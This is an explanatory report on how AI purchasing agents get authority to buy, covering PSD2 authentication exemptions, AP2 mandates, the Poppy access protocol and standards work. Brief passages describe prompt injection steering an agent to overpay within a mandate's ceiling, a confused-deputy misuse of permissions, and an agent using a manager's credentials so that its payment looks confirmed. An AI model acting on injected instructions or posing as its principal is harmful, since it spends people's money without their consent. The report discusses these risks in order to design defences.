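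With this arrangement, however, no deal can close while the buyer's authorisation server is down, and both companies have to support the same order format. A change made a minute after the token is issued would still come too late, so the buyer would need a clearance period in which to cancel.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the signing key signed exactly this content. If anyone changes €8,000 to €9,000, the check fails. The supplier can keep the signed order and show it later if the manufacturer claims to have agreed to something else.

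The signature doesn't prove that the content is true. Reid and colleagues point out that a signed log commits a company to its account of an action but doesn't prove that the action happened. The signature also doesn't prove that the right person used the key. If a colleague picks up the manager's unlocked phone and approves the order, the signature may be just as valid.

Even when the manager approves, the signature can't show that the manager understood the order. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. Someone who had to approve each change would soon stop reading them, and the signatures on unread changes would look the same as the others. The OpenID Foundation therefore recommends that people set rules in advance, including when an agent must stop for explicit approval.

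Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval harder in uncertain cases, for instance by requiring the reviewer to give a reason. They warn against putting people in a chain merely to take the blame for results they can't control. A supplier that sees only a signature can't tell whether the signer was such a person or a manager with the time, information and power to refuse.

A personal signature, like a login or an A2H approval, doesn't show how much the signer may spend for the company. A supplier should therefore prefer a statement about the order from the manufacturer itself. If the manufacturer's server issues a token for order 17, the company is vouching for the order, and the supplier doesn't need to find out who at the manufacturer may approve it. The manager's signature can accompany the token as evidence that a person was involved.

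A company's statement can still reflect a mistake or a trick. An attacker may trick an agent into misusing a genuine permission, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. In the server purchase, the buyer's own system would have signed a token for $20,000 on Monday because someone had mistakenly entered that limit.

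## How did card payments settle when the customer must be asked?

European banks and payment companies compete and keep their internal policies private, but they share a rule on when a customer must confirm a payment. Customers must confirm every electronic payment they start, unless it fits one of a short list of exemptions. The rule also determines who bears the loss if a company skips the confirmation and the payment turns out to be fraudulent.

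The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, requires the check and calls it strong customer authentication. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) specifies how the check works and when a company may skip it. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU supervisory body, drafted the regulation, which has applied since September 2019.

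An online card payment involves four parties:

- The payer is the person or company whose card it is.
- The merchant sells the goods.
- The merchant's provider collects card payments for the merchant.
- The payer's bank issued the card and decides whether to release the money.

### What the payer has to do

By default, payers must authenticate themselves to open a payment account online, start an electronic payment, or do anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. They need at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Breaking one must not weaken the others. Valid evidence produces an authentication code that works only once.

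The duty covers companies as well as consumers. But it tests whether the payer is confirming the payment, which is slightly different from whether a person has considered it. An AI purchasing agent with its manager's password and access to the codes on the manager's phone would hold two of the three kinds of evidence. The European Commission requires providers to guard against unauthorised use of both, but if such a payment got through, it would look as if the manager had confirmed it.

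### One amount, one payee

For remote payments, the regulation adds dynamic linking, which ties the approval to one amount and one payee. The payer must see both before confirming, and the code is valid only for that combination. If a payer approves €180 to a bookshop, the shop can't collect €190 and a thief can't redirect the €180 to another account.

The code resembles the digest that two approvers must approve in *Provable Compliance*, but it covers much less. The code would still be valid if the bookshop sent a different book or delivered a month late.

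When the final price isn't known in advance, as when a hotel blocks money on a guest's card, the code covers the exact amount the guest agreed to block. A company that pays several suppliers in one batch can approve the batch once, with a code tied to the total and to the list of payees. The wording doesn't expressly tie the code to each supplier's share.

### When nobody has to ask

The regulation lets providers skip authentication in these cases:

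| Exemption | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50, if earlier contactless payments since the last authentication total no more than €150 or number no more than five |
| Small online payment | Up to €30, if earlier online payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five |
| Trusted payee | The payee is on a list that the payer keeps with the bank, and the payer authenticates to create or change the list |
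| Recurring payment | Same amount and same payee each time, and the payer authenticates to set up, change or start the series |
| Fares and parking | The payer uses an unattended terminal |
| Own accounts | The payer moves money between two accounts at the same bank |
| Corporate payment process | Only business customers can use the process, and the national authority accepts it as equally secure |
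| Low-risk online payment | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

The cumulative limits deal with purchases split into smaller payments. Suppose a bank applies the €100 limit to a series of €30 online payments. The fourth payment goes through because the earlier ones total €90. Before the fifth, they total €120, so the payer has to authenticate, and the count restarts from zero. The total resets only when the payer authenticates, whereas a monthly budget would reset on a fixed date even if nobody had checked the spending. The payer's bank is in the best position to keep this total because the total covers payments to every merchant.

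Once a payer has added a supplier to a list of trusted payees, the bank may let through a payment of any size without authentication, so security depends on the step where the payer adds the supplier. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), which covers a report by EU authorities, mentions higher fraud rates in some trusted-payee cases. Fraud under secure corporate processes was extremely low in every country, according to the article, although those payments also skip authentication.

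### A €180 payment, step by step

The exemption for low-risk payments allows larger amounts to providers with less fraud. A provider calculates its rate over a rolling 90 days, separately for cards and for credit transfers:

$$\text{fraud rate}=\frac{\text{value of fraudulent remote payments}}{\text{value of all remote payments}}$$

Both lines include authenticated payments as well as exempt ones. A fraudulent payment counts even if the provider later recovers the money.

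| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a customer pays a merchant €180 by card, and the merchant's provider has a fraud rate of 0.05%. The payment is too large for the €30 exemption, and the customer has never listed the merchant as a trusted payee. The provider's fraud rate is too high for the €500 ceiling but low enough for the €250 one, which covers this payment. The provider may therefore treat the payment as low-risk if its real-time checks find no unusual spending, unfamiliar device, malware, known fraud pattern, abnormal location for the payer or high-risk location for the payee.

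With a fraud rate of 0.07%, the provider's ceiling would be €100 and the customer would have to authenticate. If the customer paid by credit transfer instead, a provider with a rate of 0.05% couldn't use this exemption for any amount.

A provider can also lose the exemption for a payment range if its fraud rate stays too high. Suppose it handles €100 million in remote card payments in a quarter, of which €50,000 is fraudulent, a rate of 0.05%. If fraud rises to €70,000, the rate becomes 0.07%, which is above the 0.06% limit, and the provider must immediately tell its supervisor what it plans to do. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption in that range, and it can resume only after a quarter at or below the limit. Auditors check the calculation method and the figures every year.

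The overall fraud rate can hide a higher rate among exempt payments. Suppose €10 million of the provider's payments are exempt and 0.3% of that value is fraudulent, while the other €90 million are authenticated and 0.02% is fraudulent. Total fraud is €30,000 plus €18,000, or 0.048% of all payments by value, so the provider keeps its €250 ceiling even though the fraud rate is 15 times as high among its exempt payments. Supervisors can detect this because providers must also record fraud separately for each exemption.

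### Who decides, and who pays

According to the EBA, either the merchant's provider or the payer's bank may apply the low-risk exemption, but the bank makes the final decision. The EBA says the bank can accept the provider's exemption or demand authentication, and can decline the payment if authentication isn't technically possible.

If the €180 payment was fraudulent, the payer's bank refunds the payer, and the merchant's provider then compensates the bank because the provider triggered the exemption. If the payer's bank skips the check on its own initiative, it bears the loss itself. This allocation comes from EBA's *Liability for fraud when SCA exemption used*, which publishes an answer by a department of the European Commission. The answer is an unofficial opinion, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the directive definitively. The answer also doesn't separately address the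 questioner's point about who pays when both providers want an exemption.

This gives the company that skips the check a reason to choose carefully. If the €180 payment carries the provider's average risk, the expected loss is 0.05% of €180, or 9 cents. Suppose a confirmation screen makes 1 in 100 customers give up, and the merchant earns €20 on the sale. Asking costs an average of 20 cents, so the merchant and its provider together do better by not asking. If the risk of fraud were 0.5%, the expected loss would be 90 cents, and they would do better to ask. These costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that authentication would stop the fraud.

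The bank also has a reason to be careful, even when someone else will reimburse it. The EBA says each side's fraud rate includes payments that the other side exempted. A bank that accepts risky exemptions from merchants' providers could therefore lose its own right to exempt payments.

A payer whose bank didn't ask for authentication loses nothing, unless the payer committed the fraud. For other unauthorised payments with a lost or stolen card, EU law lets the bank make the payer bear up to €50 of the loss. But a bank and a business customer can agree to drop these protections, so a manufacturer whose purchasing agent pays by card should check its contract with the bank.

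### When the merchant starts the payment

The duty to authenticate covers payments that the payer starts. A car-hire company may need to charge for a parking fine a week after the customer has returned the car, when the customer isn't there to confirm the payment. The payment then relies on an earlier agreement in which the customer allowed the company to collect such charges. Making that agreement online is a remote action with a risk of fraud, so the customer authenticates at that point.

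Unlike a payment under the recurring exemption, a merchant-initiated payment can be for a different amount each time. The customer's protection therefore depends on how precisely the agreement describes the later charges. An agreement to pay "fines and fuel, up to €200" leaves much less room for dispute than one to pay "any additional costs". An agent that buys while its principal is away also relies on an earlier approval, which AP2, a protocol for agent payments, records in signed form.

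Merchants also have an incentive to label payments as merchant-initiated, because the label avoids the check. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation sets clearer rules for these payments and specifies more precisely when authentication applies.

### What the fraud figures show

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (December 2025) puts payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. The fraud rate was stable at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Authenticated payments generally had less fraud than unauthenticated ones, and the difference was clearer for cards than for credit transfers.

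This supports the rule, but it doesn't measure how much fraud authentication prevents. Providers exempt payments that look safe, so the exempt group should show less fraud than a random selection would. Other unauthenticated payments, such as those that merchants start, never needed an exemption. A&O Shearman's *Revised EU Guidelines on Fraud Reporting Under the Payment Services Directive Published* (2020) explains that the EBA changed its reporting forms to count such payments separately. Comparing authenticated payments with all unauthenticated ones would mix exempt payments with those that never needed an exemption.

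Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives a larger figure, with card fraud 17 times higher for some cross-border recipients. But merchants, goods and policing also differ between countries, so authentication can't explain the whole gap.

Another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, says that only about 40% of card payments went through authentication. It notes the large number of fraudulent card payments and suggests that criminals may be exploiting exemptions. The number could also be high because people pay by card so often. By value, fraudulent credit transfers came to €2.5 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for card payments.

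Authentication does little against a criminal who persuades the payer to confirm the payment. The payer sees the correct amount and the payee's name, passes every check and sends the money to a fraudster. The EBA and ECB report that this kind of manipulation is growing. According to A&O Shearman, customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud.

The planned regulation moves some of these losses to the banks. When a criminal impersonates the customer's own bank, the bank will have to refund the full amount if the customer promptly tells the bank and the police. This right does not cover romance and investment scams, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Grossly negligent customers also lose the right, but the bank has to prove the negligence, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026).

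The regulation isn't law yet. The Council of the EU adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. If the EU publishes the text in early 2027, The Paypers expects the main fraud rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, the 2015 directive and its exemptions remain in force.

### What companies could copy for other transactions

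A manufacturer and a supplier could adopt much of this by contract. They could require a person at the manufacturer to confirm every order unless it fits a listed exemption, such as a repeat order at the same price, or an order below €500 when orders since the last confirmation total less than €2,000.

Dynamic linking would need more fields for an order than for a payment, because more can go wrong with an order. The approval should cover the goods, the delivery date and the payment terms as well as the supplier and the price. If freight costs are unknown, the manager could approve a maximum total. For a €9,800 order, a maximum of €10,200 would allow €400 for freight without a second review, and a higher total would cancel the approval.

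The combined rule for several companies already holds an order if any one of them answers "review", just as the bank can insist on authentication for a card payment.

The most useful part to copy is the rule that the company that chooses to skip a check pays for any resulting loss. The contract could make the supplier bear the loss if it ships without a required confirmation and the manufacturer never authorised the order. If the manufacturer had told the supplier that no confirmation was necessary, the manufacturer would pay. Neither company would have to reveal its agent's limit, because each would bear the cost of setting its own limit badly.

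The fraud-based ceilings are much harder to copy because a supplier can't verify an unfamiliar company's claim that only 0.05% of its agent's orders are unauthorised. Payment providers' figures are credible because auditors check them and a supervisor can demand them. Two companies would need a common authority, such as the operator of a trading exchange, to oversee their figures in the same way.

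Most companies also have too few orders to measure such a low rate. If a company finds no unauthorised orders among $n$, and the orders are independent, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. To show a rate below 0.05%, it would need:

$$n\approx\frac{3}{0.0005}=6{,}000$$

A manufacturer whose agent places 200 orders a quarter would need seven and a half years without a failure, and would probably have replaced the agent several times by then.

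Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Payment law defines how to calculate fraud rates, separately for cards and credit transfers. A bad order might be one that nobody authorised, one that the agent misunderstood, or one that the manager approved and later regretted. If two companies counted these differently, they couldn't compare their rates.

A bank can make good a fraudulent €180 payment by refunding €180. But a wrong delivery of flammable solvent can cost far more than its price, and a refund can't undo an agent's disclosure of confidential accounts to a supplier. A limit in euros is therefore a poor guide to when a person should decide on such actions.

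## How do agent payment protocols handle a purchase made while the buyer is away?

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a buyer who will be away signs a record in advance of what they authorise, called a mandate. It includes conditions such as a maximum price and a list of acceptable products. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the order itself, and the merchant and the payment companies check the order against the buyer's conditions.

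Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the transfer to 28 April 2026. Google's *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which lets an agent pay when the buyer isn't present. Developers work from that version while a FIDO Alliance working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, writes specifications for agent payments with AP2 as one of its starting points.

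Older descriptions of AP2 use different names. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* covers the 2025 version, which had intent, cart and payment mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two mandates, and each can be open or closed:

| Mandate | Open: conditions for a later purchase | Closed: one particular purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | Acceptable products and merchants | The exact basket |
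| Payment Mandate | Limits such as a maximum amount and a list of payees | The exact amount, payee and payment method |

### The buyer approves the final basket

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing manager wants two drums of cleaning fluid and will pay with a company card. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the steps of such a purchase:

1. The agent fills a basket at the supplier. The supplier signs it, which commits the supplier to deliver two drums for €388, including delivery.
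2. The agent prepares a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. It sends both to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software without a language model.
3. The manager sees the basket and the price and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the service that supplies the card details. The provider checks the mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
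5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier. The supplier checks that the basket is still the one it signed, and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
6. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a digest of the supplier's signed basket. If the supplier raised the price to €398 after the manager's approval, the digests would no longer match. UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2's mandates, has the buyer's side sign a copy of the basket that already includes the supplier's signature. Neither side can then easily claim to have agreed to a different basket.

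In step 3, the trusted surface can sign with the manager's key or with a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. If it uses the provider's key, the supplier relies on the provider's claim that the manager approved, so the supplier needs a list of providers it trusts. The sample mandates in AP2's documentation use a provider's key.

### The buyer signs conditions and leaves

Suppose the manager tells the agent, "Buy two drums of our usual cleaning fluid when the total falls to €400 or less, by 31 December."

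The agent must first tell the manager what it believes it should buy. If the manager agrees, the trusted surface shows the conditions, asks for a fingerprint or similar proof, and signs two open mandates. A shortened open Checkout Mandate might be:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "supplier-1", "name": "Supplier" }]
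    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "fluid",
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "CF-20", "title": "Cleaning fluid, ready-mixed" }
        ],
        "quantity": 2
      }]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "x": "QpSy..." } },
  "exp": 1798761599
}
```

The price ceiling is in the open Payment Mandate:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
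  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 40000 },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "supplier-1", "name": "Supplier" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..."
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "x": "QpSy..." } },
  "exp": 1798761599
}
```

The maximum is 40,000 cents. The `cnf` field ties both mandates to the agent's key, so a stolen copy is useless without that key. The `exp` field makes both mandates expire at the end of 31 December. The `payment.reference` condition ties the payment to the Checkout Mandate.

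In mid-December the total falls to €388. The agent gets a signed basket from the supplier, as before, but now it signs the closed mandates with its own key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the supplier. The credential provider and the supplier must each check the purchase against the manager's conditions using software that follows fixed rules, even if they use a language model for the rest of the sale.

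AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Its sample mandates last an hour, which is enough to buy something already on sale but not to wait weeks for a lower price. The manager could sign a new mandate every Monday, but that would add a weekly interruption.

### Which mistakes the conditions catch

Suppose the supplier sells the fluid ready-mixed as CF-20 and as a concentrate numbered CF-20C, and the manufacturer has always bought it ready-mixed.

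| Mistake | Who catches it |
|---|---|
| Delivery costs more than expected, and the total is €415 | The credential provider |
| The agent orders three drums, or adds a box of gloves | The supplier |
| The agent tries to pay a company that isn't on the list | The credential provider |
| The agent tries to buy on 2 January | The supplier and the credential provider |
| The agent takes "usual" to mean the concentrate, and the manager signs | Nobody |
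| The drums arrive in February | Nobody |

AP2 compares products by number, not by title. If the agent writes CF-20C into the mandate and the manager overlooks the extra letter, an order for the concentrate will pass every check and an order for the right fluid will fail. If the agent lists both numbers to be safe, either product will pass. So AP2 can stop the agent from departing from the conditions, but the manager has to notice a misunderstanding before signing them. Showing "ready-mixed" or "concentrate" in large type on the trusted surface would help more than a stronger signature.

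The late delivery passes because AP2 defines only two conditions for the basket, the permitted merchants and items. Companies can define their own, such as a delivery date or a right to return the goods, but every merchant that receives the mandate needs software that can test the new condition.

AP2 assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the conditions to limit the damage. If the manager had listed several suppliers, a manipulated agent could pay one of them €399 for drums that another sells for €320, but it couldn't pay €500.

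A supplier can also see the price ceiling, because the ceiling goes to the credential provider and the payment processor, and a supplier is allowed to be its own processor. The supplier has already signed its price by the time it sees the ceiling, but it could reject the €388 order and quote €399 the next time the agent asks.

Even a correct spending limit can fail if two programs interpret the number in different units. AP2 defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but a short example in the documentation gives it as 100.50 dollars. The example for `payment.budget`, which limits total spending, also uses dollars. Software that read 40000 as euros rather than cents would let the agent spend up to a hundred times what the manager intended.

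### Using the same permission twice

If the manager lists two suppliers, a faulty agent could buy two drums from each. Both orders would meet the conditions, and neither supplier would know about the other's order.

Under AP2, an agent that has presented a mandate must not try again until it receives a signed rejection. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, even though AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. AP2 allows the credential provider, the card network and the processor to reject a second purchase that breaks the rule, but doesn't require them to. The credential provider is best placed to do so if both payments go through it, so a company that lets agents buy unattended should choose a provider that rejects such purchases.

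For repeat orders, the manager can add a frequency and a budget. Suppose the agent may buy once a month, up to 12 times, for at most €400 each time and €4,000 in total. If every order costs €400, the budget runs out after the tenth. To enforce the total, somebody has to keep track of earlier purchases.

### Bringing the buyer back

A supplier that is unsure whether it can meet the buyer's wishes can require the buyer to return. AP2 gives the example of a request that doesn't name a specific product. The supplier or the credential provider sends the agent an error called `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent asks the buyer to approve the exact basket. The purchase then follows the steps for a buyer who is present.

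The bank that issued the card, the credential provider or the supplier can also require a check through 3DS2, the card industry's existing system for confirming online payments. The manager then has to respond on a page or app outside the agent's control, such as the bank's app.

AP2 makes all of these interventions optional and sets no amount above which anyone must ask the buyer to confirm. Asking can defeat the purpose of the mandate. If the price falls at three in the morning and the bank requires a fingerprint, the offer may be gone before the manager wakes up.

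They also bring back only the buyer to review a purchase. In the earlier example of an €8,000 order on 30 days' credit, the supplier's credit manager had to decide, and AP2 has no procedure for that review. AP2's first version focuses on cards and similar payments, so it suits a small order that the buyer pays for immediately better than a large one on credit. AP2 also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another.

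Some companies ask the buyer to approve the specific purchase instead of consenting in advance. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes an agent that finds a flight overnight, holds the fare and sends the customer the airline, times and total. The customer approves from a phone the next morning. This lets the customer review the purchase first, but only if the airline will hold the fare. Meta's personal agent, Muse, also guards against unwanted purchases by asking for approval before it makes a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026). It can pay through a wallet from the payment company Stripe, which protects the customer's card details by creating a separate digital version of the card for agents.

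### The schemes from OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, covers shopping and payment, according to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison by the independent tracker poppy.md. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a less reliable source, says ACP connects an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and to Stripe's payment system through a SharedPaymentToken. AP2 also uses a payment token but does not prescribe a payment method or shopping protocol.

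Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol proves an agent's identity. The supplier could use it to recognise the agent that wants two drums. The supplier would still need a mandate or something similar to learn whether the manager allows the purchase, because even a properly identified agent from an honest company can order the wrong fluid.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent deals more directly with consent. Mastercard gave it to FIDO at the same time as Google gave AP2. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how companies represent that consent and verify it as evidence. For the order of cleaning fluid, AP2 would supply the conditions, and Verifiable Intent would help a bank check later what the manager had signed.

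These schemes can work together because they cover different parts of a purchase. But a supplier that wants to serve every customer's agent may have to support several. According to the tracker, some will probably merge or disappear.

### Access to the customer's account

Besides permission to pay, an agent may need access to the manager's account with the supplier. It would use this access to look up an old order and find out which fluid is "usual", or to return the drums afterwards.

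Companies have often had to choose between blocking agents and letting them log in with the customer's password. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, according to Help Net Security. An agent with the password can do anything the customer can, and the company may not know it is dealing with an agent.

Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced an alternative on 6 October 2026. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes the three kinds of access in their Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy":

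- As a guest, the agent can check stock or ask about returns without logging in.
- With read-only access, it can look at the customer's account.
- With write access, it can also make changes.

The customer normally logs in on the company's own page and chooses the agent's access there. The announcement left both payments and limits on specific actions for later. Version 0.1 appeared on 9 October, and poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) confirms that the only choices after login were read-only and write access. An agent given write access to change a delivery address might therefore also be able to cancel an order.

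In *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026), Lane counted four drafts of the protocol in a month. Sierra announced version 1.0 on 13 November, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. A company can now name its own permissions, so a customer can let an agent see orders but not change them or see saved addresses. The company can also label a permission "irreversible", which could prompt an agent to ask the customer before using it.

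These permissions are still much broader than an AP2 mandate. In the specification's example, one permission covers any exchange, return or change to a booking, whatever its value. The October version on the Personal Agent Protocol site gives an agent access after login until the customer or the company revokes it, whereas an AP2 mandate for two drums of CF-20 ends once the agent has bought them.

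Version 1.0 doesn't include signed approvals or payments tied to an approval, though both are on the roadmap. Until then, companies can add their own checks. Mercury, a banking service, says it sends a transfer requested by an agent only after the request passes the account's approval policy. This policy works inside Mercury, but another company's agent can't read it through a common signed record.

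Adoption figures also don't show which version of the protocol a shop supports. Sierra says that every shop on Shopify's platform now publishes a file for the protocol automatically, and more than 100 companies have joined as design partners. But PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and Mercury on 17 November, and all four still had version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use.

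### Advance consent and the exact-amount rule

European payment rules normally tie a customer's approval of an online payment to one amount and one payee. When the manager approves the €388 basket, the closed Payment Mandate contains both. That matches the central part of the rule, but the bank must still accept the manager's method of approval as strong customer authentication.

The open mandate is different. The manager approved any total up to €400, and the agent later settled on €388. If the manager had listed several suppliers, the agent would have chosen the payee as well. An open mandate therefore probably doesn't meet the rule by itself, and the version 0.2 specification doesn't claim that it does. A payment could still go ahead in several ways:

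- The manager could approve a block of exactly €400 for one named supplier. The rules allow this when the final price is unknown, but it could tie up €400 until 31 December.
- The bank could treat the supplier as a trusted payee if the manager had put it on the list beforehand.
- The bank or the supplier's payment provider could use the exemption for low-risk payments. At €388, its card fraud rate would have to be no higher than 0.01%.
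- The bank could demand authentication, and the manager would have to come back.

A separate agreement for payments that the supplier starts might also work, as it does for car hire, but it is doubtful that this payment qualifies, because the manager's own agent chooses when to order and places the order.

Kaushik writes that people may consent in advance to a purchase that an agent makes later. He expects fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators to check what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. An open mandate can be used to establish all three. But this is the view of an industry body developing the standard, and the European rule sets a stricter test.

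The argument for accepting a range is that its ceiling limits the buyer's loss, and software can check every payment against it. Requiring an exact amount would also rule out useful instructions, such as buying when the price falls, because the buyer cannot know the exact price in advance. The argument against is that a manipulated agent can spend up to the ceiling. If €388 is a fair price, the agent could waste €12 under a €400 ceiling and €612 under a €1,000 ceiling. A regulator that wanted to permit advance consent could therefore require a named payee, a short expiry and a ceiling close to the expected price.

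In a dispute over a wrong purchase, the signed mandates and receipts can show what the manager approved and what the supplier agreed to deliver. AP2 leaves the dispute procedure and the rules on who is liable to others. For the concentrate, the evidence would favour the supplier, because the manager's mandate names CF-20C.

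## What have standards bodies agreed so far?

AP2 lets each company decide when a buyer must come back to confirm a purchase. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and the OpenID Foundation have agreed on ways to transmit a permission and to ask a person for approval. Neither has published a standard on when an agent must wait for a person before making a commitment to another company. NIST, the US standards institute, started a programme on agents in February 2026, but its work on agents' identity and authority has so far produced principles and requests for comment.

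### What each document commits a company to

NIST's documents on agents range from a plan of work to a list of principles, and software can't conform to either. A supplier therefore learns very little when a customer says its purchasing agent "follows NIST".

A published standard has fixed wording, so two companies can build software from it separately and expect the results to work together. One example is RFC 9396, the IETF standard that lets a token carry the terms of a single order. Companies may still ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to use it.

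A supplier that builds from a draft standard may have to rebuild, because the draft can change or expire. An IETF draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC mark their drafts with "pr", as in prEN 18229-1, their planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight for the EU's AI Act.

Guidance documents advise companies but do not specify message formats. They include *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which contains NIST's ten principles, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's IMDA. ISO/IEC 42105, from the two main international standards organisations, also gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems.

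A standards body publishes a concept paper while it is still deciding what to do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies whether a NIST project on the subject would be useful and what it should cover. Each reply represents only its sender. For example, the OpenID Foundation told NIST about a gap between expectations of agents and what developers have implemented, but its reply does not commit NIST or other companies to closing that gap.

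| Body | Document | Date | Status | Does it fix when an agent must wait for a person before dealing with another company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | RFC 9396, permission for a single order | 2023 | Published standard | No. Companies choose the terms |
| IETF | RFC 9470, step-up | 2023 | Published standard | No. The service that receives the request decides when to demand a fresh login |
| IETF | Drafts by McGuinness and Zehavi | 2026 | Drafts | No. They cover records of delegation and the details of refusals |
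| OpenID Foundation | CIBA, approval on a separate device | 2021 | Published standard | No. The company using it decides when to ask |
| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February 2026 | Plan of work | No |
| NIST | Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | February 2026 | Draft, open for comment until 2 April | No. It contains questions about human approval |
| NIST | Ten design tenets by Booth and others | 27 October 2026 | Guidance in a blog post | No common threshold. Each organisation applies the tenets according to risk |
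| IMDA | *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* | January 2026 | Government guidance | No. It suggests checkpoints for a company's own agents |
| ISO/IEC | 42001, management of AI systems | 2023 | Published standard | No. Each company sets its own controls |
| ISO/IEC | 42105, human oversight | In development in 2025 | Guidance in preparation | Its subject is the oversight of AI systems, not messages between companies |
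| CEN-CENELEC | prEN 18229-1 | In development in 2025 | Draft | Its subject is high-risk systems under the AI Act |

### NIST's plan for agent standards

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, dated 17 February 2026, gives the programme three pillars:

1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and support US leadership in international standards bodies.
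2. Support open-source protocols that a community of developers writes and maintains.
3. Carry out research on the security and identity of agents, so that more sectors can use them with confidence.

NIST plans to play a supporting role in the first two, since industry leads on the standards and developer communities maintain the protocols. It plans to advance only the third through its own and its partners' research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as it was then called, is in charge and works with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation.

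NIST's main reason is fragmentation. Companies may adopt few agents if people don't trust them and the agents can't work with each other or with outside systems.

NIST promised research, guidelines and "further deliverables" in the following months, as well as listening sessions, starting in April, on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors. Approval rules are not among the announcement's three pillars. They could still come up in the research on identity, because a system has to distinguish an agent from a manager to determine which of them approved an order.

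This work now appears under different names. NIST now writes "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", following a September 2026 executive order that set the terminology for federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines SI agents as systems that can take in information from their surroundings and act on their own to pursue a goal. They typically combine at least one generative model with software that gives it tools. Despite the new name, the guidance also covers systems that aren't unusually capable, such as an agent that orders cleaning fluid.

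### The concept paper's questions about human approval

In their paper, Booth and colleagues at NIST ask how to identify agents, control what they may do and keep reliable records. The proposed project would be run by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and explains how others can copy them.

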